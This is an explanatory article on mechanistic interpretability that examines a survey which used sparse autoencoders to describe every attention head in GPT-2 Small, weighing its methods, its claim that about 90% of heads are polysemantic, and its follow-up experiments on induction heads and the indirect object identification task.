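# Surveying every attention head in GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoders: findings and caveats

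## How the survey tied sparse-autoencoder features to individual heads

In March 2024, Robert Krzyzanowski, Connor Kissane, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published *We Inspected Every Head In GPT-2 Small*, a survey of the 144 attention heads in a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention heads carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. GPT-2 Small has roughly 100 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads. The survey was an interim report from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains researchers in AI safety. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's output by studying its internals. Krzyzanowski examined each head, and the authors concluded that over 90% of the heads do more than one job.

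The researchers wanted to know what each head does across ordinary text. Most earlier research had started from a task and looked for the heads that mattered to it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists several heads found this way, including name mover heads, heads that compare numbers, and successor heads, which continue a sequence such as "15, 16". Such work shows what a head contributes to the chosen task, but not what it does the rest of the time. Head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero) was an exception, because Callum McDougall and colleagues studied it over the model's whole training distribution in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They found that its main role is to reduce the prediction of a token when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. This accounted for 76.9% of the head's impact. That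 study took a full paper to cover one head, and the survey needed a method that took far less work per head.

### What an attention head computes

GPT-2 Small breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Every layer adds its output to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attention head works in three steps. The head first multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to get a value vector. It then assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one (the attention pattern) and adds up the value vectors using those weights. Finally, an output matrix converts the sum into a vector that the model adds to the current token's running vector.

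The sum in the middle step is the z vector. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.1 on "store", its z vector is 0.9 times the value vector of "Mary" plus 0.1 times that of "store". In GPT-2 Small each z vector has 64 entries. The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs add. As Elhage and colleagues point out, converting each z vector separately and adding the results therefore gives the same output as joining all 12 end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix.

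Reading a z vector directly is hard because the parts of a network rarely have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons and heads with several roles polysemantic, and those with one role monosemantic. A suspected cause of polysemanticity is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own combination of neurons, called a direction, and if only a few features occur at once.

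### Sparse autoencoders on a whole layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary with many more directions than the activations have dimensions, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. For the survey the equation was

z_cat = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b + ε

Here z_cat is the joined z vector of one layer on one token, dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active, b is a constant, and ε is the part of z_cat that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the entries of z_cat, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the fᵢ, and the penalty drives nearly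 all of them to zero on any given token. Some features stop firing during training. The survey largely used the recipe of Bricken and colleagues, which periodically resets such features.

They trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that grew out of the survey, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) explain that several heads may write a feature together, and an SAE that receives only one head's output would catch a fragment of it. They had found such a feature in a two-layer model. It was active in questions that begin with "Which", and three heads each contributed substantially to it. They used the z vectors instead of the layer's final output because the output matrix mixes the heads together, while z_cat, the joined z vectors, keeps them apart. The final output is a linear function of z_cat,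 so they expected the same features in either place. With 12 heads of 64 entries each, z_cat has 768 entries, and so does every direction dᵢ. The first 64 belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on.

### The attribution score

One can therefore cut any feature's direction into 12 slices and compare their lengths. Write d(i,k) for the slice of feature i that belongs to head k. The weight-based head attribution is

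h(i,k) = ‖d(i,k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i,j)‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector and the sum runs over the 12 heads of the layer. Suppose one slice has length 0.6 and the other eleven have length 0.05. The lengths add up to 1.15 and the first head scores 0.52. If all the slices are equally long, every head scores 1/12, or 0.083. For each head the authors sorted the layer's features by this score and read the ten at the top.

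The paper's own example, feature 29342, scores 0.49 on head 7.9, close to the score in the worked example. A score near one half understates how concentrated such a feature is in one head. In the worked example, the long slice holds 93% of the direction's squared length, and the eleven short slices count heavily only because the formula adds lengths without squaring them.

Other features are spread across several heads. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists one from layer 2 of these same SAEs, labelled "people's names", with top scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.16 on heads 2.2, 2.4 and 2.9. Such features tend to rank low for every head, however important they are to what the heads do jointly. Kissane and colleagues accept that the method, which deliberately selects features that depend mostly on one head, misses behaviour that arises from several.

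There is some evidence that features with high scores for a head reflect what that head does. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and predicts that token again. Head 6.9 was already known to be an induction head. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (February 2024), the post that released the SAEs, the same four researchers tested the 158 layer 6 features that scored at least 0.5 on this head. They checked in real text whether each feature stayed off when a pair of tokens first appeared and came on when the pair was repeated. By their threshold, a pass rate of 60%, 117 of the 158 behaved like induction features. None of a random sample of features scoring below 0.2 did. Head 6.9 is a favourable case, though, because its features are unusually uniform.

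The formula also ignores how often a feature fires, because it uses only the SAE's weights. A Neuronpedia page for layer 7 shows a feature that scores 0.41 on head 7.10, high enough to suggest that it is a good guide to that head, but the share of tokens on which it is active rounds to 0.000%. Another feature that almost never fires, in layer 9, scores between 0.07 and 0.09 on all 12 heads, according to Neuronpedia. A random direction would score about the same, so the SAE may never have learned anything there, even though an automatic labeller described the feature as "the word 'each'".

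The score also doesn't measure how much of a head's output a feature carries. On a given token that amount is the slice d(i,k) multiplied by the activation fᵢ, and the ranking ignores fᵢ. A feature that fires strongly on every twentieth token and scores 0.3 may account for far more of a head's output than one that fires weakly on one token in ten thousand and scores 0.52, but the rare feature ranks higher. A smaller distortion arises because the slices are measured before the output matrix acts, and that matrix can stretch one head's contribution and shrink another's. The top ten are therefore the features that a head writes most exclusively, which may not be the ones that matter most to its work. A job that a head shares with its neighbours can be missing from the list.

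### Direct feature attribution

The authors regarded a ranking based on activations as the better one. It rests on direct feature attribution (DFA), which uses the encoder's weights and the z vectors that actually occur on a token. Before the encoder replaces negative values with zero, and leaving its constants aside, the activation of feature i is a plain sum over heads:

fᵢ = w(i,0)·z₀ + w(i,1)·z₁ + … + w(i,11)·z₁₁

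Here w(i,k) is the part of the encoder's weights that applies to head k, and each dot product is that head's contribution. Replacing negatives with zero doesn't change positive numbers, so the breakdown holds whenever the feature is active. Each z vector is a weighted sum of value vectors, so with the attention pattern held fixed, every head's term splits into contributions from individual earlier tokens. For a feature that predicts "17" after "15, 16", DFA can identify which earlier number the information came from. It cannot show why the head attended to that number, because it takes the attention pattern as given.

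To rank heads, one computes these contributions over a large body of text, squares them, and divides each head's total by the total for all heads. The result is the fraction of variance the head explains. In the two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found that one induction head explained 94% of the variance of a feature that predicts a repeat of the word "board".

Calculating variance explained takes much more computation than comparing slices of the decoder weights, and the survey used the slices. The authors found that the two measures correlated on a random selection of heads, and they expected the order of features to stay roughly the same. They named head 8.5 as one of a few where the top features agreed less well, and recommended that anyone reproducing the work use variance explained. The team had seen a disagreement before. For the "Which" feature in the two-layer model, one head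 was important according to DFA but not according to the decoder weights, and they said they did not fully understand why. Most of the survey's lists would probably look similar if ranked by variance explained, but a description that rests on one head's list is less secure. Switching measures would not account for how often features occur either, since variance explained is still a share within one feature, and that share can be as large for a rare feature as for a common one.

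### How good the autoencoders were

All of this depends on the SAEs' dictionaries of features. The authors trained the 12 SAEs on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, each overnight on a single graphics processor. Each dictionary has 24,576 features, or 32 for every entry of z_cat, except those for layers 5 and 7, which have twice as many. The shares of dead features (those that practically never fire) below come from *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, and the other figures come from Kissane and colleagues.

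| Layer | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Dead features | Live features judged interpretable (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 13% | 97% (82–100%) |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 49% | 87% (69–96%) |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 20% | 97% (83–100%) |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 8% | 77% (58–90%) |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 5% | 97% (83–100%) |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 40% | 80% (61–92%) |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 28% | 77% (58–90%) |
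| 7 | 19 | 83% | 58% | 70% (51–85%) |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 37% | 60% (41–77%) |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 48% | 77% (58–90%) |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 41% | 80% (61–92%) |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 84% | 63% (44–80%) |

Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Replacing a layer's z vectors with zeros raises the loss, and "loss recovered" is the share of that increase avoided by replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction instead. If the loss is 3.0 in the original model, 3.5 with zeros and 3.1 with the reconstruction, the SAE avoids 0.4 of the 0.5 increase, so loss recovered is 80%.

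The percentage depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. If zeroing had raised it to 13 in the same example, the same reconstruction would have recovered 99%. A high percentage can therefore mislead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that their largest SAE, on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They were replacing the running vector itself, and zeroing that vector wrecks the model's predictions. Zeroing one attention layer does less harm, so the figures in the table are probably less inflated. Kissane and colleagues still concede that zero may be too harsh a baseline and that replacing activations with their average might be fairer. They chose zero to match earlier work, and advise others to record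 the raw losses too. Even a sound percentage would be only partial evidence of an SAE's quality, since *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, treats a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

To produce the interpretability figures, two of the paper's authors examined 30 randomly chosen live features per layer. They accepted a feature only if they saw a clear pattern in both its 20 strongest examples and weaker ones. Because the sample is small, the 60% for layer 8 is compatible with anything from 41% to 77%, and most differences between neighbouring layers could be chance. Such ranges account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the raters, who expected to have erred in both directions. The earlier post looked at the first 30 features of each layer, and its figures differ by up to eight percentage points. The percentages also exclude dead features,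 which leaves roughly 3,900 of the 24,576 features in layer 11.

On average across the layers, 80% of random features had an evident meaning. If a head's top-ranked features were no clearer than random ones, about two in every ten would have no evident meaning, and about four in layer 8. Someone deciding whether ten features belong together could easily mistake one of those for evidence that the head has a second role.

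## What reading ten features per head found

For each of the 144 heads, Krzyzanowski opened the ten features with the highest attribution scores and looked for a pattern in each feature, then for a theme connecting all ten. Each feature's page showed passages in which it was active, the earlier tokens that contributed most to it, and the next tokens it made more likely. He used what he found to write a brief description of each head. The authors call these descriptions a rough guide to each head's most salient effects.

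Ten features for each of 144 heads makes at most 1,440 distinct features, since two heads may share some. He therefore read about 0.4% of the 344,064 features in the 12 dictionaries, or about 0.7% of those that aren't dead. In layer 11, where most features are dead, he read about 3% of the live ones.

### How the features change from layer to layer

The survey's broadest finding is that features grow more abstract up to layer 9 and less abstract after it. In layers 0 to 3, they mostly track single tokens and pairs of tokens. The six highest-ranked features of head 0.1, for example, are all variants of "of". Some early heads already have features for topics, including six of the ten in head 0.8, one of which tracks text about cars. Features for grammatical structures and families of related verbs appear from layer 4 onwards. Layers 7 and 8 add features for phrases about reasoning, time and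 distance. Eight of the ten features of head 7.9 concern reasoning or justification, and they draw on earlier words such as "believe" and "clearly".

Head 8.1 has one of the clearest patterns. Each of its ten features draws on an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and makes the same preposition more likely to come next. The authors suggest it is a "preposition mover", which they list as a new type of head. Layer 9 contains some of the most complex concepts. The features of head 9.0 respond to text about what is happening to time, where someone should focus, and actions done to eyes. Head 10.5 deals with counterfactuals and tense, through words such as "if", "had" and "until". Layer 11 mostly makes grammatical adjustments and completes pairs of tokens. Nine of the ten features of head 11.4 copy a single letter from earlier in the text.

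In a count upwards from layer 0, 39 of the 144 heads showed a surprising group of features that no earlier head had shown. Which heads qualify depends on the direction of counting, because a group that occurs in several heads counts only for the first one reached.

The trend is the impression of one reader, Krzyzanowski, who presumably knew which layer he was reading. The authors did not measure abstraction. The trend also describes only what was distinctive about each layer, since simple features for single tokens and web addresses continue into the later layers. The decline at the end is the least certain part, because layer 11 has so few live features that its SAE may have failed to learn abstract ones that the layer contains.

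Layers 5 and 6 were the hardest to interpret head by head, even though random features from these layers scored fairly well. Random features scored lowest in layers 8 and 11. These results can both be right because a head's top ten features are not a random sample, and one of them can have an obvious meaning without having anything in common with the other nine.

### Comparison with heads that others had studied

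Several heads in GPT-2 Small already had known roles, so the authors could use them to check the method. They report that Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads these were, so the check was partly blind. His descriptions matched known induction heads, successor heads, previous token heads (which attend to the token just before the current one) and duplicate token heads (which attend to an earlier copy of the current token). All ten features of head 6.9 were induction features. The survey recovered two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

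A more recent classification allows a wider comparison. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) sorts 36 of the 144 heads into seven classes. It builds on Wang and colleagues (2023), who traced how the model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". In that account, name mover heads copy the right name, S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, and backup name movers can take over from the name movers.

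Yamagiwa and colleagues used new measurements to revise the list's entries for duplicate token, previous token and induction heads. They gave the model 128 sequences, each with 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the position its role requires. A dash in the table marks a class without this score.

| Head | Survey's description | Class in Yamagiwa and colleagues | Score |
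|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Duplicate token head (9 of 10 features) | Duplicate token | 0.703 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token head (8 of 10 features) | Duplicate token | 0.660 |
| 4.11 | Previous token head (all features) | Previous token | 0.988 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | Induction | 0.927 |
| 6.9 | Induction head (all features) | Induction | 0.925 |
| 9.9 | Copying, usually names, with some induction | Name mover | – |
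| 0.1 | Variants of "of" (top 6 features) | Duplicate token | 0.133 |
| 2.9 | An entity, followed by what it did | Previous token | 0.362 |
| 7.9 | Reasoning and justification | S-inhibition | – |
| 10.6 | Official titles | Backup name mover | – |

Kissane and colleagues list 43 notable heads, 19 of which are among the 36 in the newer classification. The two descriptions agree for nine of these. Eight of the nine belong to the three classes with attention scores, and each scores at least 0.66. Four heads that Yamagiwa and colleagues class as previous token heads, but the survey describes differently, score between 0.33 and 0.41. The survey therefore seems to detect an attention pattern that a head follows most of the time, but miss a weaker tendency.

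Some of the differing accounts are compatible, because a class such as "previous token" specifies where a head attends, while the survey's descriptions mostly concern the content it passes on. Head 2.9 could often attend to the previous token and, when an entity is there, write a feature about that entity. For head 0.1, the survey's description may even fit better than the class. The head's duplicate token score is only 0.133, but it scores 0.918 as an identity head, which attends to the current token. An identity head attending to "of" could well write a feature for "of".

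Head 4.7 is a similar case. The survey calls it a weak or non-standard duplicate token head, while Yamagiwa and colleagues identify it as an identity head. Both kinds of head carry information about a token identical to the current one, so their features could easily look alike. Yamagiwa and colleagues also gave each head only one class, though they acknowledge that many heads have several functions.

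An analysis that did not use an SAE offers some independent support for the description of head 10.6. It identified the vocabulary items that align best with the directions in which each head writes. For head 10.6, many of these relate to politics, which is close to "official titles". The analysis could not establish that the head makes such words more likely in practice.

The survey found no features typical of the IOI role in some heads involved in the task, and suggests that IOI is probably not their main job. This is plausible, since few sentences in ordinary text have the form of the task, but weak SAEs may also have failed to capture the role. When Kissane and colleagues replaced attention outputs with SAE reconstructions on IOI sentences, the preference for the right name stayed roughly the same for layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably for layers 7 and 8, which contain all four S-inhibition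 heads. The reconstructions for layers 9 to 11 also had substantial errors.

The SAEs did capture some of these roles. When Kissane and colleagues started from individual features instead of heads, they found features that predict a name from earlier in the text. Heads 9.9 and 9.6, both name movers, contributed most to these features. Other features suppress a repeated word, and head 10.7, the copy suppression head, contributed most to those.

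### How many heads have more than one role

The survey's best-known number comes from sorting the heads by how well their ten features fit together.

| Annotator's judgement | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues treat only the first 14 as candidates for having a single role. That leaves 130 heads, or 90.3%, so they conclude that over 90% do at least two different tasks. One more candidate would have lowered the figure to 89.6%. They write "at least 90%" in their summary and "about 90%" in the main text, and the second wording suits the evidence better.

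Whether a head counts as polysemantic depends largely on which features are considered related. All ten features of head 5.10 recognise a context and make words that belong to it more likely. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the authors accept that it could be called a general context head with a single role. He was more lenient with head 9.0, marking it as a possible single-role head although its features range from time to eyes. Head 9.9 has the same mark, although its description mentions both copying and induction.

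It is also slightly unclear which heads belong in the 14. The survey's list of notable heads marks heads 2.3 and 4.7 as candidates. The later paper's version of the list removes both marks, but the total is still 14.

A looser standard would lower the figure but not reverse the conclusion. If head 5.10 and the eight heads with minor exceptions counted as having one role, 121 heads, or 84%, would still count as polysemantic. The authors also regard polysemanticity as a matter of degree, since a head with two roles is much easier to understand than one with ten, but the percentage includes both equally.

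### How far the ten features can settle the matter

According to Kissane and colleagues, finding that a head's top features are unrelated refutes the idea that it has a single role, but finding that they are related supports the idea only weakly, because ten is a small number and the ranking may favour one role over another. For example, at least 158 features score 0.5 or more on head 6.9, and the researchers read only ten. They conclude that the survey's count is a lower bound on the share of polysemantic heads.

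The second half of this argument is sound, but the first half is too strong. The authors warn that an SAE may learn misleading features, which they call red herrings, and that a reader may miss a more abstract theme. Either mistake could make a head with one role look like it has several. The count would be a lower bound only if every feature that failed to fit reflected something the head really does.

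A rough calculation shows how much damage unreadable features could do. Suppose that every head had just one role, and that each of its top features had a 20% chance of being unreadable, which is the average rate for random features. The chance that no more than two of the ten would fail to fit is

0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ + 45 × 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.11 + 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.68

About 98 of the 144 heads should then have had at most two misfits, or about 93 using each layer's own rate instead of the average. Krzyzanowski found only 22 such heads. The expected number would fall to 22 only if about 41% of the top-ranked features were unreadable, twice the rate for random ones. Unreadable features probably account for some of the 130 verdicts, but not most.

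The calculation does not account for themes that the reader failed to see. Missing a theme affects a whole head at once, as it may have done with head 5.10, and the frequency of this mistake is unknown. Kissane and colleagues say that they spent little time on each head, looked at the example passages fairly shallowly, and often relied on subjective judgement in their research. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second reader would have chosen the same groups. The team confirmed two roles for one head, 10.2, with an experiment.

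The ranking tends to miss behaviour that several heads produce together, so a head could also have roles that never appear in its top ten features. Such missed roles would mean the true share of polysemantic heads is higher than the survey found, while mistakes in reading the features would mean it is lower.

### Rules that explain when a feature is active

The survey's descriptions do not explain why a head attends to one token and not another, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on each of the 144 heads, largely following Kissane and colleagues' recipe. Training on each head separately misses features that several heads write together, but it allows a close study of what a single head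 computes.

Their rules rest on two numbers. Let k be a feature of an earlier token, q a feature of the current token, and u the encoder direction of the head feature that needs explaining. Then

value score(k) = u · (W_V d_k)

attention score(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

Here d_k and d_q are the directions of k and q in another SAE, trained on the model's running vectors. The matrix W_V produces the head's value vectors, and the matrices W_Q and W_K determine its attention pattern. A positive value score means attending to k increases the activation of the head's feature. A high attention score means a token with feature q tends to attend to an earlier token with feature k.

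When both scores are high, the feature follows a skip-gram rule and becomes active if k occurs anywhere before q. One feature in layer 0 follows the rule "If … then". In an absence rule, some other earlier token attracts the attention but has a negative value score, so its presence keeps the feature off. A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs. For example, a feature of head 0.10 tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

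Friedman and colleagues tested skip-gram rules on 100 features from each head. The rules had to separate the passages that activated a feature most strongly from an equal number of random passages in which it was inactive. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in higher layers generally needed more rules, and the rules still predicted them less accurately. This weakly supports the impression from the survey that features become more complex with depth, at least up to layer 9. The support is weak because the poorer fit may be due to the SAE features used to build the rules.

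Reading only a feature's strongest examples can miss absence rules. One feature in layer 0 is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who reads the top examples will see web addresses and describe the feature accordingly. They won't see the exception, because a passage that suppresses the feature cannot be among those that activate it most. The weaker examples on the survey's pages don't solve this, since the feature is active in all of them too.

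To check that such tokens have this effect, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of the suppressing token to the start of passages that fitted a skip-gram rule in the first layer. Activation fell as the number of copies rose. It is less clear how common absence rules are. The paper reports them for over a quarter of first-layer features in one place and over a third in another, and for a majority of features overall. The test behind these figures is lenient, because a feature passes if any of 24,576 input features would attract more attention than k while having a negative value score. With so many candidates, one may turn up even if it rarely matters in real text. In ordinary passages that matched a skip-gram rule, the suppressing feature was also present between 5% and 25% of the time.

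A description in the survey can therefore fit every example that Krzyzanowski saw and still leave out a condition. This weakens the descriptions of individual features more than the count of polysemantic heads. A feature for web addresses that doesn't activate on Twitter links still belongs with other features for web addresses, and it still looks out of place among features about prepositions.

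## What experiments on particular heads confirmed

An experiment that doesn't use the SAE can catch both misleading features and mistakes in interpreting them. The team used the features to form hypotheses about head 10.2, two induction heads in layer 5 and the IOI task, then tested them by changing the model's input or activations. Krzyzanowski had described the heads, and Kissane ran these tests. The results don't depend on how well the SAEs reconstruct a layer, so they are firmer than the survey's other findings, but they cover only a few heads.

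### Digits and web addresses in head 10.2

Two kinds of feature stood out in the top ten for head 10.2. One kind makes a digit from earlier in the text more likely to recur, as in a page with the captions "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8". The other is active in web addresses, such as just after "pic.twitter.com/", and makes the jumbled letters and digits that follow more likely.

Kissane and colleagues wrote a set of artificial prompts for each behaviour. The digit-copying prompts contained a noun and a digit, some filler text, and then the same noun, after which the model should repeat the digit. The web-address prompts began with "https://t.co/" and continued with a random identifier. The researchers replaced the output of each layer 10 head with zeros, one head at a time, and recorded the average change in loss. On both sets, zeroing head 10.2 changed the loss more than zeroing any of the other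 11 heads.

No model can predict a random identifier exactly. The loss on those prompts presumably depends on whether the model predicts a jumble of characters rather than an ordinary word, and head 10.2 seems to help with that. This has little in common with copying a digit, so the result supports the view that the head has at least two roles. It may have more, since Wang and colleagues list it as a backup name mover in the IOI task, although copying a name is similar to copying a digit.

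The test leaves open the possibility that head 10.2 matters more than its neighbours on every kind of text, in which case removing it would do the most damage on any tasks the researchers chose. A third set of prompts, on which removing the head made little difference, would have ruled this out.

The team also tried to check other heads on ordinary web text, but reported in a footnote that the results were messier. They wrote simple rules to find passages where a head should show its supposed behaviour, but their hypotheses were often too broad. For example, a head labelled "succession" might handle only integers, and would then do nothing in many of the passages that the rule picked out. The results for head 10.2 were clearer than those for other heads, so they are little help in estimating how many of the other 129 heads that the survey counted as polysemantic would pass a similar test.

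### Two induction heads in layer 5

An induction head may need one matching token or several to make its prediction. Suppose a text mentions the "New York Times" and later reaches the word "York" again. A head that needs only one matching token will predict "Times" whatever comes before "York". A stricter head will predict it only if the preceding word is "New". In general, the first head completes AB…A with B, and the stricter head completes ABC…AB with C. Kissane and colleagues use the term long-prefix induction for induction that matches at least two tokens.

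Layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, and nobody had explained why the model has both. Their top features suggested that 5.1 follows the strict rule and 5.5 the loose one. For example, each head has a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. The four tokens before the hyphen matched an earlier passage in the strongest example for 5.1, compared with only one token in the strongest example for 5.5.

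The researchers ran four tests of this idea without the SAE. Three of them compared the heads as the length of the match varied:

- They generated sequences of random tokens with repeated stretches of different lengths and measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would predict next. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 on short matches. Head 5.1 rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 once two or more tokens matched.
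- They measured how much each head's output directly raises the model's score for the correct next token, ignoring any effect through later layers. This rose sharply with longer matches for head 5.1 and stayed roughly constant for head 5.5.
- They took a random sample of training text and kept the places where a head put a substantial share of its attention (0.3 or more) on a token other than the one that marks the start of the text. Head 5.1 was mostly attending to tokens that followed a long match, and head 5.5 to tokens that followed a match of one.

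For the fourth test, the researchers found real examples of long-prefix induction in the training text and replaced the token before the last matching one with a random token, so that only one token still matched. In the example above, this would turn the second "New York" into something like "lamp York". The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. This is the most convincing of the four tests, because changing a single token in natural text almost stopped head 5.1 from doing induction.

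The usual test for induction heads, which uses repeated random sequences like those of Yamagiwa and colleagues, could not have separated these two. In such sequences, every match after the first token or two is long, so a strict head and a loose head would both score well.

Earlier studies of particular tasks also fit the division, although their authors were not looking for it. Wang and colleagues include head 5.5 among the induction heads in the IOI task, but not head 5.1. In a typical IOI sentence, the repeated name follows different words each time, so only one token matches. In another task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and "the year 17" gives a match of three tokens. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, list seven heads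 from the model's circuit for this task, including both 5.1 and 5.5.

Earlier work had reported long-prefix induction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on small two-layer models whose induction heads also matched longer patterns. Replacing such a head's attention with a simple one-token rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference from removing the head, and adding the ABC…AB pattern recovered another 10%. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) reports long-prefix behaviour in both induction heads of another two-layer model. Krzyzanowski and Kissane did not know of that result when they examined GPT-2 Small. Their work added evidence that two heads can divide the work, with one specialising in long matches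 and the other handling short ones.

They also ran the random-token test on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model from the same family, and saw signs of both kinds of head. This suggests that the division is not unique to GPT-2 Small. The evidence is weaker than for GPT-2 Small because it consists only of attention scores on artificial text.

### The word "and" in the IOI task

In the IOI sentence about John and Mary, the model has to avoid the repeated name, "John". Wang and colleagues found that induction heads help by sending a "positional signal" about where that name first appeared, but could not say what the signal consisted of. It might have been the name's place in the sentence, or its distance from the repetition.

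Kissane and colleagues looked for it in the layer 5 SAE. They measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between its scores for "Mary" and "John", then zeroed the SAE's features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average preference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. All three respond to repeated tokens. Two matter most when the name first appeared before "and", as "John" does here, and the other matters most when it first appeared after "and", as in "Mary and John". They found similar features in layers 3 and 6 with the same procedure, and concluded that the signal is simply which side of "and" the name was on.

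To test this without the SAE, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences, copied the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and put them into the original run. They scored the result on a scale where 0% is the model's preference with those outputs set to zero and 100% is its normal preference.

In one test they replaced all the names and added filler text at the start and between the two appearances of the repeated name. This changed the names' positions and the distance between them, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of its preference. In the other test they only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model retained about 43%.

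The 93% result is strong evidence against the simpler readings of the signal, since the signal survived when place and distance changed. The results do not establish that "and" alone determines it. With other substitutes, the model retained between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"). "Plus" works much like "and", and the layer 3 feature also responds to names joined by "or", so the model may track joining words in general. Some of the remainder may come from using zero as the baseline, because zeroing removes everything those layers contribute at that token, including information unrelated to position. Neither test moved the name to the other side of "and", which would have shown how far the preference falls when the signal is wrong.

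Kissane and colleagues also used the features to trace how later heads use the signal, following it through head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, to head 9.9, a name mover. The signal reduced the name mover's attention to the name after "and" when that name was the repeated one, and increased it when the repeated name came before "and". The S-inhibition head was therefore partly promoting the right name, not just suppressing the wrong one. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores over 100 prompts. This part of the analysis relies on SAEs throughout, so it is less secure than the replacement tests.

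### SAE features compared with features built from labels

The three layer 5 features helped researchers form a hypothesis that was correct or close to it. Makelov and colleagues used the same task and model to study the harder question of whether SAE features are precise enough to control the model. Nanda worked on both projects.

They used labels to build a dictionary of features for comparison. Each IOI sentence has three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for one value of an attribute, such as "the other name is Mary", is

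u(Mary) = average activation when the other name is Mary − average activation over all sentences

An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three such features, one for each attribute. To change "Mary" to "Anna" inside the model, one subtracts the "Mary" feature and adds the "Anna" feature. If the dictionary is good, the model should then predict the same thing as it does with activations from a real sentence about Anna.

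Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), an earlier version of the paper with the same title, reports that the labelled features agreed with the real activations more than 80% of the time in every test. SAEs trained on web text did much worse. The researchers often had to change 32 or more of their features to get a statistically significant effect, which could amount to replacing nearly the whole activation. These SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on IOI sentences with their directions fixed at random.

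The 2025 version is more favourable to SAEs, mainly because the researchers tried newer designs. Two of these, gated and top-K SAEs, were competitive with the labelled features when the researchers changed just two features at a time. Standard SAEs remained markedly worse, except in a smaller trial on the year-completion task. There, changing two features gave the same prediction as the real activations 90% of the time, compared with 38% when nothing was changed. But all of these SAEs had trained on sentences from the task itself, and standard SAEs trained on web text still did worst.

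The survey's SAEs have the standard design and were trained on web text, so the unfavourable result is the relevant one. It applies only by analogy, because Makelov and colleagues trained their SAEs on individual heads instead of whole layers and did not tune them exhaustively. The two studies largely agree on what the induction heads represent. The web-text SAEs for heads 5.5 and 6.9 contained features for the order of the names. The dataset could not be used to test whether "and" mattered, because every sentence joined the names with "and", so the first name was always the one before "and".

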